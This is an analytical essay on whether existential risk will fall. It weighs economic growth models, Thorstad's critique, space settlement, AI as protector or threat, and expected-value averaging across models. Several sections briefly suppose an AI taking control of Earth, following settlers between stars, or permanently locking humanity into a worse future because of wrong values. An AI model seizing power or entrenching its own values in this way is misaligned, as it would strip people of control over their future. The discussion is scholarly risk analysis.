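Under the best policy, people shift money to safety until another 1% spent on consumption would do them as much good as the safety it could buy. The benefit of 1% more consumption is proportional to c^(1 − γ), which shrinks as people get richer if γ is above 1. The benefit of 1% less risk is proportional to the risk multiplied by the value of the future. That value eventually levels off because people discount the future and each life has a maximum value. Risk must then fall in proportion to c^(1 − γ) to keep the two benefits in balance.

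For each tenfold fall in risk, consumption per person must rise a hundredfold if γ is 1.5, or tenfold if γ is 2 (own arithmetic). Cutting risk from 0.1% a year to 0.1% a century would therefore require consumption to rise about 10,000-fold if γ is 1.5, which would take someone from $20,000 a year to $200 million. If γ is 2, a hundredfold rise would be enough (own arithmetic).

Wealth could therefore plausibly make risk several times lower, but the extremely low risks that give the future astronomical value require either very long growth or a high γ. A high γ also limits how much wealth can improve each life, which makes the astronomical value thesis harder to defend. If γ is 1.5 and a year of life is already worth four times a year's consumption, a life today has two thirds of the greatest value that consumption could ever give it (own arithmetic). Someone who relies on the Kuznets curve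 can still expect more people in later centuries, but can't also expect wealth to make each life thousands of times better.

### What the version with Trammell changes

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, simplify the economics and make technology itself dangerous. Technology, A, is the most that people could consume if they took no precautions. It grows at a fixed rate, so this version doesn't need a growing population, although it also doesn't explain where the growth comes from. Policy sets x, the fraction of possible consumption that people keep. They give up the rest for safety, by banning a risky process, for example, or by paying for pandemic detection. Actual consumption is Ax, and the annual risk is

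δ = δ₀ × A^α × x^β

Here α measures how much new technology raises risk if policy stays the same, and β measures how much risk falls when people give up consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner require α to be positive, so that technology is dangerous on balance, and β to be greater than both α and 1. If β exceeds α, people can always use new technology to reduce risk without consuming less than before. Otherwise, they could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

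Under these conditions, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. At first, people give up no consumption, and risk rises with technology. Later, they give up a growing share of what they could consume, and risk falls towards zero even though their consumption still grows.

In the simulation, technology grows by 2% a year, γ is 1.5, α is 1 and β is 2. The annual risk is 0.1% today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, compared with 19.3% in the earlier simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α, β and δ₀ partly so that risk would start to fall around then, to make the illustration clearer, so the higher chance of survival doesn't reflect new evidence that the future is safer.

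Once risk is falling, it eventually drops by about 0.4% of its level each year, or a third each century. At that pace, falling from the peak to 0.1% a century would take about thirteen centuries, by my arithmetic. This is much slower than the sudden drop in Thorstad's model, but people face less danger during the decline.

Both simulations also start with a risk of about half Thorstad's 20% a century. If we scale up each risk curve to match his rate, the chance of survival falls to about 38% in the newer simulation and 2.5% in the older one. This ignores the extra safety that people would buy if they faced more danger. But even a 2.5% chance of reaching a safe period lasting a million centuries would make the cut in risk from 20% to 18% worth about 600v (own arithmetic).

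### When technology is the danger

Thorstad's main objection to the first model, as Harris summarises it, is that consumption doesn't drive the most worrying risks. Carbon emissions may grow with consumption, but an engineered pandemic could come from one laboratory however much everyone else consumes. If the danger comes from technology, there is little reason to expect it to fall because rich people are willing to consume less.

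Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their new model is robust to this criticism. They are right that consumption is no longer the source of the danger, since in their model better technology raises risk unless policy changes. Risk falls because richer people are willing to accept stricter controls on technology.

But the model still assumes that controls can work if people pay enough for them. This is plausible for a large reactor, which a government can inspect or close, but less so for a pathogen that a few people could make cheaply from published instructions. A richer society could pay for vaccines and better ventilation, but nobody knows whether such defences would improve faster than the weapons. The condition that β exceeds α assumes that they could. So the new version answers the objection about consumption but leaves open the harder question of whether we can control dangerous technologies.

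Safety technology can also create danger. A system that could push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could also push a harmless asteroid onto one. In Aschenbrenner's first model, however, safety output only lowers risk. If ε is 0.4 and q is 0.5 in that model, catastrophe is avoidable only when β is above about 0.27. His illustrative value for β is 0.3, so side effects that cancelled just over a tenth of the benefit of safety work would make catastrophe certain (own arithmetic).

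The later version answers this objection better, though only in part. Its measure of technology covers both protective and dangerous inventions, so it can count asteroid deflection among the developments that raise risk. But it still depends on policy being able to contain these side effects.

### Faster or slower growth

If each level of technology carries its own annual risk, the total risk of passing through that level depends on how long we stay there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the total as

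∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA

where dA/dt is the speed of technological progress. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level and so halves the total risk, provided that the total was finite to begin with. If it was infinite, catastrophe was certain anyway. Stopping altogether would be disastrous, because the same annual risk would then continue for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about going backwards. Annual risk may have been much lower in 1924, but a world that returned to that year's technology would probably have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

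In their example, technology jumps forward by ten years today. This raises the chance of surviving indefinitely by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of risk. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would raise that chance by about 0.9 points. But the jump would also raise the chance of catastrophe over the next 15 years from 1.7% to 2.1%, because more dangerous technology would arrive sooner (own arithmetic). So someone who cares about long-run survival would want to speed technology up, but might want to slow it down if they cared only about the near future.

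The earlier simulation gave similar results. Doubling population growth to 2% for 30 years raised the chance of long-run survival from 19.3% to 20.8%. A temporary boom lowered that chance by 0.17 percentage points, because it exposed people to extra danger without making them permanently richer.

These results assume that protective and dangerous technologies speed up together, or that policy responds well when they don't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple case in which neither is true. If risk is proportional to the level of technology, and safety policy improves at a fixed pace regardless of that level, faster progress can turn a good chance of survival into certain catastrophe.

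Some risks also come from developing a technology, as in an experiment with a new virus. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, in contrast to the state risk of living with technology that already exists. They represent it by multiplying the annual risk by (dA/dt)^ζ. If ζ is 1, each experiment is equally dangerous whether we run it now or later, so going faster doesn't change the total risk, though never running the experiment would be safer. If ζ is above 1, running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in turn, so going faster raises the total risk unless policy responds.

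If policy responds well, a brief acceleration lowers total risk once people have started giving up consumption for safety, as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. This result assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at the same cost. That assumption is reasonable for testing wastewater to catch outbreaks early, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this part of their work is not a thorough study and that other plausible models might give the opposite result.

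In the newest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast technology should grow to minimise total risk. They find that the safest rate is typically positive "and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog article, goes too far in taking this as support for the view that businesses and governments escape risk by moving faster. The article itself quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can raise transition risk and that the safest rate can be finite. A finite safest rate could be lower than the present one, in which case slowing down a little would be safer even though stopping would not.

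### Who would pay for safety

In both models, one planner decides how much safety to buy for everyone, but safety from extinction is a global public good. A country that pays for it protects the whole world and cannot charge anyone else for the benefit, so it has a reason to spend too little and hope that others spend more. Clean air is easier to provide, because many of the people who pay for it also breathe it.

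Aschenbrenner concedes this point. He says the Kuznets curve should not be taken as a prediction about any particular country, and he defends the best policy as an ideal that future institutions will probably aim for. That is a reasonable use of a model, but it doesn't show that those institutions will come close to the ideal.

Suppose the world had 25 equal countries, each responsible for one twenty-fifth of the risk, and each government counted only the harm to its own citizens. Each would give safety one twenty-fifth of the weight that a world planner would. With the other values in the newer simulation unchanged, countries would wait about 145 years instead of 25 before giving up any consumption for safety. Annual risk would peak at about 2%, and the chance of surviving indefinitely would fall from 65% to roughly 1% (own calculation). Risk would still fall eventually as people in every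 country got richer, but humanity would probably not survive that long.

Real countries can make treaties, and some are much larger than a twenty-fifth of the world. But rivalry could make things worse than in this example. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, points out that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how much people consume. Wealth would then fund these dangers as well as protection.

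The later version doesn't answer this objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still assume the best policy for most of their results, and they say that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion about growth. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments now do far less about existential risk than even a conventional discount rate would justify. The case for the Kuznets curve therefore depends on political change as well as wealth.

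There is some evidence that richer societies move towards safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points to the growing share of research and of total spending that goes to health, a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with American-style health, safety and environmental regulation, and more research on alternative energy. Most of this spending protects the people who pay for it, or at least their fellow citizens. It supports the claim that rich people value their lives more highly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they will pay to protect the whole world.

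### Science, AI and the discount rate

Clancy asks whether faster science does more good than harm if it also helps people design deadly viruses. In his model, science makes people richer and healthier, but at some point it also brings a sudden rise in the annual risk from engineered pandemics, which starts what he calls the time of perils. Speeding up science makes both the benefits and the time of perils come sooner.

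Unlike Trammell and Aschenbrenner, he doesn't assume that faster science will also bring the end of the danger sooner. Advances in AI might eventually provide a defence against engineered viruses, for example, and may owe little to the academic science that a philanthropist funds. Faster biology would then lengthen the dangerous period, because the period would start earlier but not end earlier.

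Clancy finds that, if we leave out the end of civilisation, the benefits of science outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15% of people a year. The forecasts he takes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are well below that. But when extinction is included, one version of his model implies, on the experts' forecasts, that we shouldn't speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The superforecasters' implied annual extinction risk is 140 times lower, so on their forecasts the threshold would be at least about 14,000 years (own arithmetic).

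He leaves the reader to supply the value of the long-run future, so his model can't show whether that value is astronomical. On the constant-risk model, the future is worth 400 years of present welfare if risk is 20% a century, which is already above the experts' threshold, and about 100,000 years if risk is 0.1%, which is above the superforecasters' threshold too (own arithmetic).

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. "p(doom)" is the probability that such AI leads to human extinction. The paper compares futures in which AI brings enormous wealth with futures in which it takes control and people die out, either at once or later. A planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build the AI at all if some risk remained. This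 result can reverse if extra consumption can raise wellbeing without limit, because the gains from a good outcome may then outweigh the risk.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. If so, governments already fall short of the best policy that the Kuznets curve depends on. But a high willingness to pay for safety doesn't show that the far future has astronomical value, because people also have strong reasons to protect themselves and their children.

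Discounting makes this difference very large. Aschenbrenner's simulation and his joint one with Trammell both discount at 2% a year. At that rate, an endless future of constant value is worth only 50 times as much as the present year, and 86% of that value comes from the first century. Welfare 500 years from now counts about 1/22,000 as much as welfare today (own arithmetic). A planner using this rate would spend almost as much on safety if humanity were certain to end in 500 years as if it could survive forever.

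In the two Kuznets-curve models, the discount rate describes how much the planner cares about the future when choosing policy. The resulting chance of survival is not discounted, so a longtermist can combine it with a separate estimate of what a long future is worth. But a planner's willingness to pay already includes the planner's discounting, so a longtermist can't use it to measure what a long future is worth.

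## Judging whether institutions, space settlement or AI will end the danger

Wealth might end the danger, but so might wiser institutions, settlements beyond Earth or advanced AI. To reconcile pessimism with the astronomical value thesis, any of these has to reduce the risk greatly, soon and for a very long time. In Thorstad's table, cutting a 20% risk by one-tenth was worth 160v only because the risk fell 2,000-fold, to 0.01% a century, after two centuries. Humanity could then expect to last about another million years (own arithmetic).

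### Wisdom, unity and patience

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because people had become powerful much faster than they had become wise. Ord agrees in *The Precipice*. He describes humanity as a single agent, still in its infancy, that could grow up by acquiring virtues such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. Humanity could acquire these virtues without individual people changing much, just as a court can be impartial even if every judge on it has prejudices, provided its rules make them check one another.

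Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow quickly, or how much that would reduce risk. He also considers Bostrom's more modest suggestion that an optimist could expect prejudice to recede this century and people to get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad accepts that this may happen, but thinks such familiar trends are far too weak to end the time of perils.

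Political unity would make governments care more about extinction, because a government that cares only about its own citizens counts only part of the harm. Thorstad says many countries have at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting them would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to whoever governs.

This is a useful way to set a limit, but the population figure is wrong. Only India and China have more than 5% of the world's people. Each has about 17%, so their incentive would rise about sixfold. It would rise about 24-fold for the United States and more than a hundredfold for Britain (own arithmetic). Twentyfold is still a fair round number for the largest powers. It is generous to assume that risk would fall in full proportion to the rise in incentive, because people usually take the cheapest precautions first. On that assumption, risk would drop from 20%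 to 1% a century, and the one-tenth cut would be worth only 1.6v, even if humanity united within two centuries.

Thorstad's limit leaves out some of what unity could do. Countries build many of their most dangerous weapons because they fear each other, and a united world would have less reason to build them. Unity could also keep people alive until something else ended the danger. In the earlier example of 25 separate countries, growing wealth would eventually have driven the risk down, but the countries started paying for safety too late for humanity to have much chance of surviving until then.

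More patient governments might also help. Short election cycles reward quick results, and people who haven't been born can't vote. Some countries have tried citizens' assemblies or official commissioners to speak for future generations. Thorstad grants that such reforms have drawn more attention to the climate, but he doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

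Thorstad admits that several virtues together could achieve more than one. A planner who discounts the future at 0.1% a year instead of 2% gives a long, safe future twenty times as much weight. Combined with a twentyfold gain from unity, this gives a factor of 400. If risk fell by that factor, to 0.05% a century, the one-tenth cut would be worth about 32v after two perilous centuries and about 5v after ten (own arithmetic). Reducing risk that far would be an extraordinary political achievement, but the cut's worth still wouldn't be astronomical unless value also grew.

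The improvement would also have to last. In a reply to comments on his forum post, Thorstad points out that people will invent more destructive technologies and that more irresponsible leaders will control them. Political virtues can disappear, and even a 1% chance per century of losing them for good would limit the value of the safe period to about 100v, as in the earlier example of a permanent relapse.

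### Nearby planets

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer whom Thorstad discusses, argues that settling space is humanity's only realistic way to survive in the long term. Sagan reached a similar conclusion, and Elon Musk gives humanity's survival as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars. A single disaster can kill everyone while we all live on one planet, but if people lived on many planets, with different governments and ways of life, killing them all might take an unlikely series of separate disasters.

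Like the backup copies in Sandberg and Armstrong's example, settlements protect people only from dangers that strike them independently. Suppose each settlement has a chance *p* per century of destruction from local causes, while some shared cause has a chance *c* of destroying every settlement at once. With *n* settlements, the chance of losing all of them in a century is

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

As *n* grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and the total approaches *c*. The table shows the total for different splits of a single settlement's 20% risk between local and shared causes, assuming that survivors replace any lost settlement before the next century (own arithmetic).

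| Shared risk per century | 1 settlement | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 20% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 1.03% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 20% | 11.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If all the danger were local, ten settlements would make extinction extremely unlikely. If half of it were shared, the second settlement would remove most of the local danger and the next eight would add almost no protection. With a shared risk of 10% and a perilous period of two centuries, the one-tenth cut would be worth about 0.2v (own arithmetic).

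Natural dangers are mostly local, since asteroid impacts or supervolcanic eruptions are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But pessimists think natural risk is tiny, and Ord puts the risk from climate change over the next century at one in 1,000. If space settlements removed natural risk, climate risk and the risk of nuclear war, they would lower Ord's total of 17% by about 0.2 percentage points (own arithmetic). Most of the remaining risk comes from AI and engineered pathogens.

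Thorstad doubts that settlements in our solar system would protect us from an AI takeover or a deliberate pandemic. An AI that had taken control of Earth could probably overcome a few colonists on Mars, and people who could infect everyone on Earth might well infect the colonists too.

One commenter on the forum post replied that an engineered disease would have a much harder time on Mars, where people would live behind airlocks and constantly monitor their air. Thorstad agreed that COVID would probably not have reached Mars, but he had in mind a stranger virus that spreads to everyone without symptoms and only then becomes deadly. The commenter answered that more colonies would still help, because attackers would need longer to infect them all and someone might detect the virus in the meantime.

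They are partly talking about different dangers. An accidental laboratory leak is close to a local risk, and a settlement on Mars could greatly reduce the chance that it kills everyone. A patient attacker who wants to kill everyone is closer to a shared risk. If half of Ord's 3% for engineered pathogens came from accidents and settlements removed that half completely, his total would fall from about 17% to about 15% (own arithmetic). That reduction is worthwhile but far smaller than a 2,000-fold fall.

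The commenter also thought that people overestimate humanity's chances of rebuilding after a collapse. Settlements elsewhere could make rebuilding easier. If there were a 5% chance this century of a nuclear war that ended civilisation, and one in ten such collapses were permanent, nuclear war would add 0.5 percentage points to existential risk. That is five times Ord's figure for nuclear war, but only a twentieth of his figure for AI (own arithmetic).

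### Distant stars

Other stars offer better protection because of their distance. The nearest star system is more than four light years away. Ćirković notes that if nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years may have years to prepare for a catastrophe that begins elsewhere.

Thorstad accepts that space settlement might protect our very distant descendants, but says it will come many millennia too late for the pessimist. His critics think it could happen sooner. One suggested that the number of settlements, including artificial ones in the asteroid belt, might double every century, giving about a million after twenty centuries. Thorstad thought that rather fast. Another critic thought people might get beyond the solar system within five to ten centuries.

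The value of the one-tenth cut depends heavily on when risk falls. In Thorstad's table, the cut is about three times as valuable if risk falls to 0.01% after five centuries as it is if the fall comes after ten. A fall after fifty centuries adds almost nothing to the cut's value. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take over 400 years to reach the nearest star (own arithmetic), so interstellar settlement could lower risk within five centuries only if it started very early.

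Distance also protects people only if they can use the warning it gives them. Another commenter, who broadly agreed with Thorstad, thought that sending advanced weapons between stars was probably feasible but that building trust over such distances was hard. An AI that had taken over one star system could follow the settlers to the next at least as fast as they had travelled. Some writers Thorstad cites argue that settling space would increase existential risk, for instance by contributing to military conflict.

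More settlements could then mean more potential attackers. If each settlement had a 0.1% chance per century of launching something that destroyed every settlement, including itself, a hundred settlements would create a shared risk of 9.5% a century (own arithmetic). *c* in the formula above would then rise with *n*, and past some point each new settlement would make humanity less safe.

### AI as a protector

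One of Thorstad's critics gave a reason to think that humanity will face the danger from superintelligent AI only once. If the first such system doesn't destroy us, any later one will have to compete with an AI that matches it and has a head start. A larger share of the remaining risk would then be the kind that space settlements could reduce.

Shulman, quoted earlier on the chance of risk approaching zero, expects more than this, for reasons that *Duration of the time of perils* reproduces. He argues that wealth and technology would make people immune to natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, and advanced technology would let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter. Local production would help economies recover from disruption, and AI with the right goals would block AI with the wrong ones. In the full comment, he adds that AI police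 could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

The ban matters most to the calculation because it explains why low risk would last. Shulman thinks the world will probably move between unstable arrangements until it reaches a stable one, and then stay in it. This helps the pessimist even if nobody can predict when it will happen. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk each century and, whenever it survives one, has a 10% chance of entering a stable arrangement with a risk of 0.01%. It then has a 29% chance of reaching stability before a catastrophe, and the one-tenth cut in this century's risk is worth about 71v. If the chance of becoming stable is only 1% a century, the cut is worth about 10v (own arithmetic).

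No political arrangement has lasted close to a million years. Rulers die and their successors want different things. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders, and foreign enemies invade. Advanced AI could remove all these causes of change. An AI system could copy its goals exactly and check the copies against each other, machines could replace reluctant officials, and a world government would have no foreign enemies.

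But checking copies against each other can find random errors but not a mistake that was there from the start. Such a mistake would be a shared cause of failure, like the one in the settlement example. One commenter also suggested that an expanding alien civilisation might take over regions we had settled, which would keep existential risk above zero however well we governed ourselves.

As noted earlier, a value of a million v requires a risk as low as 1.6 in 100 million per century. Nobody can base an estimate that low on experience, because no such arrangement has ever existed. The figure would also have to include the chance of a permanent return to danger.

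Another commenter argued more directly that any AI able to kill people on other planets could also greatly reduce existential risk if it had the right goals. This is partly persuasive, since both tasks take great power. But protecting people may be harder than killing them, because a protector has to stop every serious attack, since one success is enough for an attacker. The commenter who worried about interstellar weapons added that a protective AI would have to keep good values for several million years and cooperate with AIs in distant colonies, whose values might differ.

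AI may not be the only possible basis for such stability. One critic thought that people organised in new ways could probably build institutions robust enough to provide it, but that this was far beyond present abilities. He admitted he had not worked out the argument.

### Why Thorstad leaves AI out

*High risk, low reward* mentions whether AI could protect humanity only in a footnote, on the grounds that the answer depends on too many difficult questions for one paper. In *David Thorstad*, a 2025 episode of their podcast on ethics in medicine and science, Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad why he is generally reluctant to speculate about such things.

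Thorstad said that a forecast reflects the truth, random error and the forecaster's biases. When a question is very hard and the forecasters belong to a community with shared opinions, he said, error and bias make up almost all of the answer. He preferred not to make a forecast because he thought people would take it seriously anyway. He believed others give speculation too much weight, and cited as evidence that effective altruists had together revised, by orders of magnitude, their views about what was likely to kill everyone.

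He also said that nobody had written up the argument at length. The longest version he could think of was a forum comment of a paragraph or two, presumably Shulman's, and he said that replying to it would mean "fighting speculation with speculation". He may be understating how much has been written, since his footnote cites a 2014 book by Bostrom for the idea of a single power that manages existential risks.

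The hosts suggested that arguing against biased estimates might help to correct them. Thorstad agreed, and said this was why he had written a paper against the *singularity hypothesis*, the idea that AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was far more intelligent than people. But philosophers had defended that idea in print, and he wanted people who think AI will end the time of perils to publish a defense of their view too.

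That is a sensible policy for choosing what to write about, but it leaves the calculation incomplete, because the value of reducing risk depends on the chance that risk will fall for *any* reason. Leaving out AI's protective role gives the same answer as being certain that AI will never help. Thorstad recognised this in his forum replies, where he said that many effective altruists base the time of perils hypothesis on AI, that his objections covered only the versions that don't rely on it, and that his post could simply show how much depends on getting AI right.

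It is also hard to justify counting AI as a present risk while leaving it out of the future. Someone who thinks speculation about superintelligent AI is worthless should ignore both its dangers and its benefits. On Ord's figures, that leaves a risk of about 7%, which is a much less pessimistic view. Someone who still counts the danger needs a reason to think that AI could destroy civilisation but never protect it. Thorstad isn't being inconsistent, because he doesn't think existential risk is high. But most of the pessimists he argues against already believe in very powerful AI.

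### How AI could prolong the danger or make a bad outcome permanent

AI could also make the dangerous period longer. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They also expect that rogue groups will find it easier to cause a catastrophe as AI systems skilled in hacking and virology spread.

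Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligent AI will give people, including the power to create other dangerous technologies, rather than the AI escaping control. On this view, people who find an AI rebellion implausible dismiss the risk too quickly. He also thinks much of the work on giving AI the right goals brings catastrophic capabilities closer. If he is right, an AI that does exactly what its owner wants could still prolong the time of perils.

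This is especially worrying if many people own one. Suppose 10,000 groups had the means to cause human extinction. The total risk would reach 20% a century if each group had just a one in 45,000 chance, roughly, of doing so. Lowering the total to 0.01% would require cutting each group's chance to about one in 100 million (own arithmetic). Good intentions alone almost certainly wouldn't achieve this, though good defences might.

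A single governing power, whether an AI, a human government or some combination, could stop other groups from using such technology. The outcome would then depend on its goals. A reader's comment on the forum post *Here Are The Pathways* describes an AI with the wrong values that permanently locks humanity into a much worse future than it could have had. That future might be merely disappointing, or it might be a moral catastrophe in which people live well while other conscious beings suffer for their convenience, as in factory farming, until the end of the universe. The comment doesn't treat concentrated power as bad in itself, since competing AIs could also do terrible things.

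An outcome as bad as that would be an existential catastrophe, so permanence helps the pessimist only if the permanent outcome is good. In the example where the world had a 10% chance per century of becoming stable, the one-tenth cut in extinction risk was worth 71v. If half the stable arrangements were worthless, the cut would be worth 36v. If half were as bad as the others were good, it would be worth about 0.07v, which is less than under constant risk (own arithmetic).

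Estimates of how likely AI is to make things permanent therefore don't measure safety. A commenter quotes Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, who discussed what might happen if people developed AI this century that could automate scientific progress. He put at least a 25% chance on enough of the future becoming fixed to make this the most important century of all for intelligent life in our galaxy. He had in mind stable civilisations that might last for billions of years, but their values could be good or bad. To use his figure in the calculation, a pessimist would also need to know how likely those values were to be good.

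### What the past tells us about the future

Humanity's long survival shows that risk was low for most of the past. If risk is 20% a century now, it has risen enormously, and most of the rise has probably come since 1945. One of the commenters on Thorstad's post used this to compare four hypotheses:

- Risk was always low, and the evidence that it is high now is mistaken.
- Risk was always high and will stay high.
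- Risk was low until recently, is high now and will stay high.
- Risk was low until recently, is high now and will become low again.

A pessimist has already rejected the hypothesis that risk is low now, and our survival is very hard to explain if risk was always high. The remaining hypotheses are a lasting rise in risk and a temporary one. The historical record fits both equally well because they differ only about the future. The commenter concluded that nobody should give a temporary rise less than a 10% chance without a strong argument for a lasting one.

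Thorstad had suggested a far lower starting point in the same discussion. Few quantities in nature rise sharply, then drop to almost nothing and stay there forever, so he thought most people would give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million, or even a billion, without a specific argument for it. This seems too confident. A risk that jumps to 20% and stays there forever would also be unusual, and we can't conclude much from the low probability of one strange path until we compare it with the alternatives.

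A second commenter gave better reasons for doubting the figure of 10%. Astronomical value requires risk to fall quickly to a very low level, and that is only one way a rise in risk could be temporary. Several simple patterns also favour lasting danger. If large, sudden changes are rare, present conditions will probably continue. If risk follows a trend, it will keep rising. If it goes up and down, the high periods will return. The first commenter admitted overlooking this last possibility. He said such general reasoning might justify between 90% and 99.9% confidence against the hypothesis, but not the much higher confidence he took Thorstad to be claiming.

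He also compared humanity's position with dangers to individual people. Someone who survives a serious infection, or is shot at and missed, usually returns to an ordinary risk of death. Hardly anyone repeatedly faces a one-in-four chance of dying. But he conceded that a person's risk rarely falls far below its ordinary level afterwards. For humanity, the ordinary level is the natural risk, so even if the comparison holds, it supports a value of at most about 160v for the one-tenth cut.

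The comparison may not hold, because a body recovers when an infection clears, but people don't forget how to make nuclear weapons or pathogens. The second commenter said that a one-off disturbance was probably a poor model for risks from technology. But he granted that technology probably has an upper limit, so risk would eventually level off, though nobody knows when or at what level.

The first commenter also asked readers to imagine going to sleep now and waking in the 41st century. Most would probably not expect the new world to be as dangerous as this one. But by waking up, they learn that humanity survived, which is evidence that the risk fell. Suppose a sleeper starts with even odds between a constant 20% risk per century and a fall to 0.1% after two centuries. Humanity has a 1.2% chance of lasting twenty centuries if the risk stays constant and a 63% chance if it falls, so on waking,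 the sleeper should be about 98% sure that it fell (own arithmetic). When deciding what to do now, we need the 50% chance the sleeper gave before going to sleep.

Thorstad's strongest reply is that the pessimists' own reasoning about technology implies that risk should rise. They say risk is high because people have invented such powerful things, and future inventions will be more powerful still. He told Pierson and Gibert that pessimists therefore need risk to fall sharply and permanently while its supposed cause keeps growing. If risk instead rose by five percentage points each century from 20%, humanity would have a 0.3% chance of surviving ten centuries, and the one-tenth cut would be worth only about 0.06v (this report's calculation).

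This puts the burden of argument on people who expect risk to fall, but it doesn't show that risk will keep rising. Technology also helps people detect diseases, deflect asteroids and recover from disasters. The danger depends on the balance between these abilities and the power to destroy, and one rise since 1945 is too little evidence to predict how that balance will change over thousands of years.

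Another commenter observed that engineers routinely make failures thousands of times less likely, and thought that civilisation should be harder to break than an aeroplane. But engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes, and nobody could study an extinction. People can learn from smaller disasters and near misses, which gives reason for hope about pandemics and nuclear war. Such learning may help much less with the first AI system capable of taking control, because that system might not make a small mistake first.

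## Combining rival models of the future

The arguments about wealth, institutions, space settlement and AI leave it uncertain whether existential risk will fall. The value of the cut from 20% to 18% depends on the model. It is 0.1v if the risk never changes, for example, and 160v if the risk drops to 0.01% per century after two perilous centuries. Someone deciding what to do now needs a single figure that takes account of every model they think might be right.

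### Averaging over models

Getting a single figure by using only the most likely model's answer ignores what is at stake if another model is right. Fire insurance shows the problem. A house will most likely never burn down, in which case the insurance is a waste of money, but people buy it because a fire is possible and would cost them a great deal.

Expected value theory treats models of the future in the same way. We work out what the action is worth under each model, multiply by our *credence* in that model (how confident we are that it is right, from 0 to 1), and add up the results. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century and gives the other 1% to a fall to 0.01% after two centuries. For them, the cut is worth

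0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v ≈ 1.7v

This is 17 times what the likeliest model implies, though still far from astronomical. If the later risk is one in 100 million a century instead of 0.01%, the cut is worth 1.6 million v under the time of perils model, and the average is about 16,000v. The model this person considers 99% likely then contributes less than a hundred-thousandth of that average. But if they give the fall in risk a probability of one in a million instead of 1%, it adds only 1.6v (own arithmetic).

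To combine rival models, we have to average the values they give, not their inputs. Suppose someone is sure that the danger will end after two centuries, but thinks the later risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%. The cut is worth 16v at 0.1% and 160v at 0.01%, so its expected value is 88v. If we averaged the two risks first, we would put 0.055% into the formula and get only 29v (own arithmetic).

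When an unlikely model accounts for nearly all the value, we also need to know how well the action would work under that model. Suppose a project would cut this century's risk by a tenth if risk is constant but only by a thousandth if risk is going to fall, perhaps because the dangers are different. The average value then drops from 16,000v to about 160v (own arithmetic). Evidence that the project works under the likelier model, constant risk, would hardly change that average.

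### How much credence is enough

If each of the two perilous centuries carries a 20% risk, the safe period adds about 0.016v × p/r_l to the value of the one-tenth cut, where p is the credence that risk will fall and r_l is the later risk. The table, calculated for this report, gives this contribution for various values of p and r_l.

| Credence in the fall | Later risk 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
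|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16v | 1,600v | 160,000v | 16 million v |
| 1% | 1.6v | 160v | 16,000v | 1.6 million v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.016v | 1.6v | 160v | 16,000v |
| 1 in a million | 0.00016v | 0.016v | 1.6v | 160v |

Only the ratio of p to r_l matters. If one hypothesis puts later risk a hundred times lower than another does, it is worth more to the pessimist only if its probability is more than a hundredth of the other's. A 1% credence in a fall in risk therefore tells us very little until we know how large the fall is.

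For the average to reach a million v, someone would need about 62% credence in a later risk of one in 100 million, or 0.6% credence in a later risk of one in 10 billion. If the perilous period lasted ten centuries, they would need 3.7% credence in a later risk of one in 10 billion, and even certainty that the later risk was one in 100 million would not be enough (own arithmetic).

Credence often does shrink as the claimed risk gets lower. Suppose the later risk is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1% a century, so it has a one-in-ten chance of being below 0.1%, a one-in-a-hundred chance of being below 0.01%, and so on. As noted earlier, the expected value of the safe period is then infinite. But including lower risks raises the value of the cut slowly, by only about 3.7v for each tenfold step down. Including every risk down to one in a trillion adds about 37v in total (own arithmetic).

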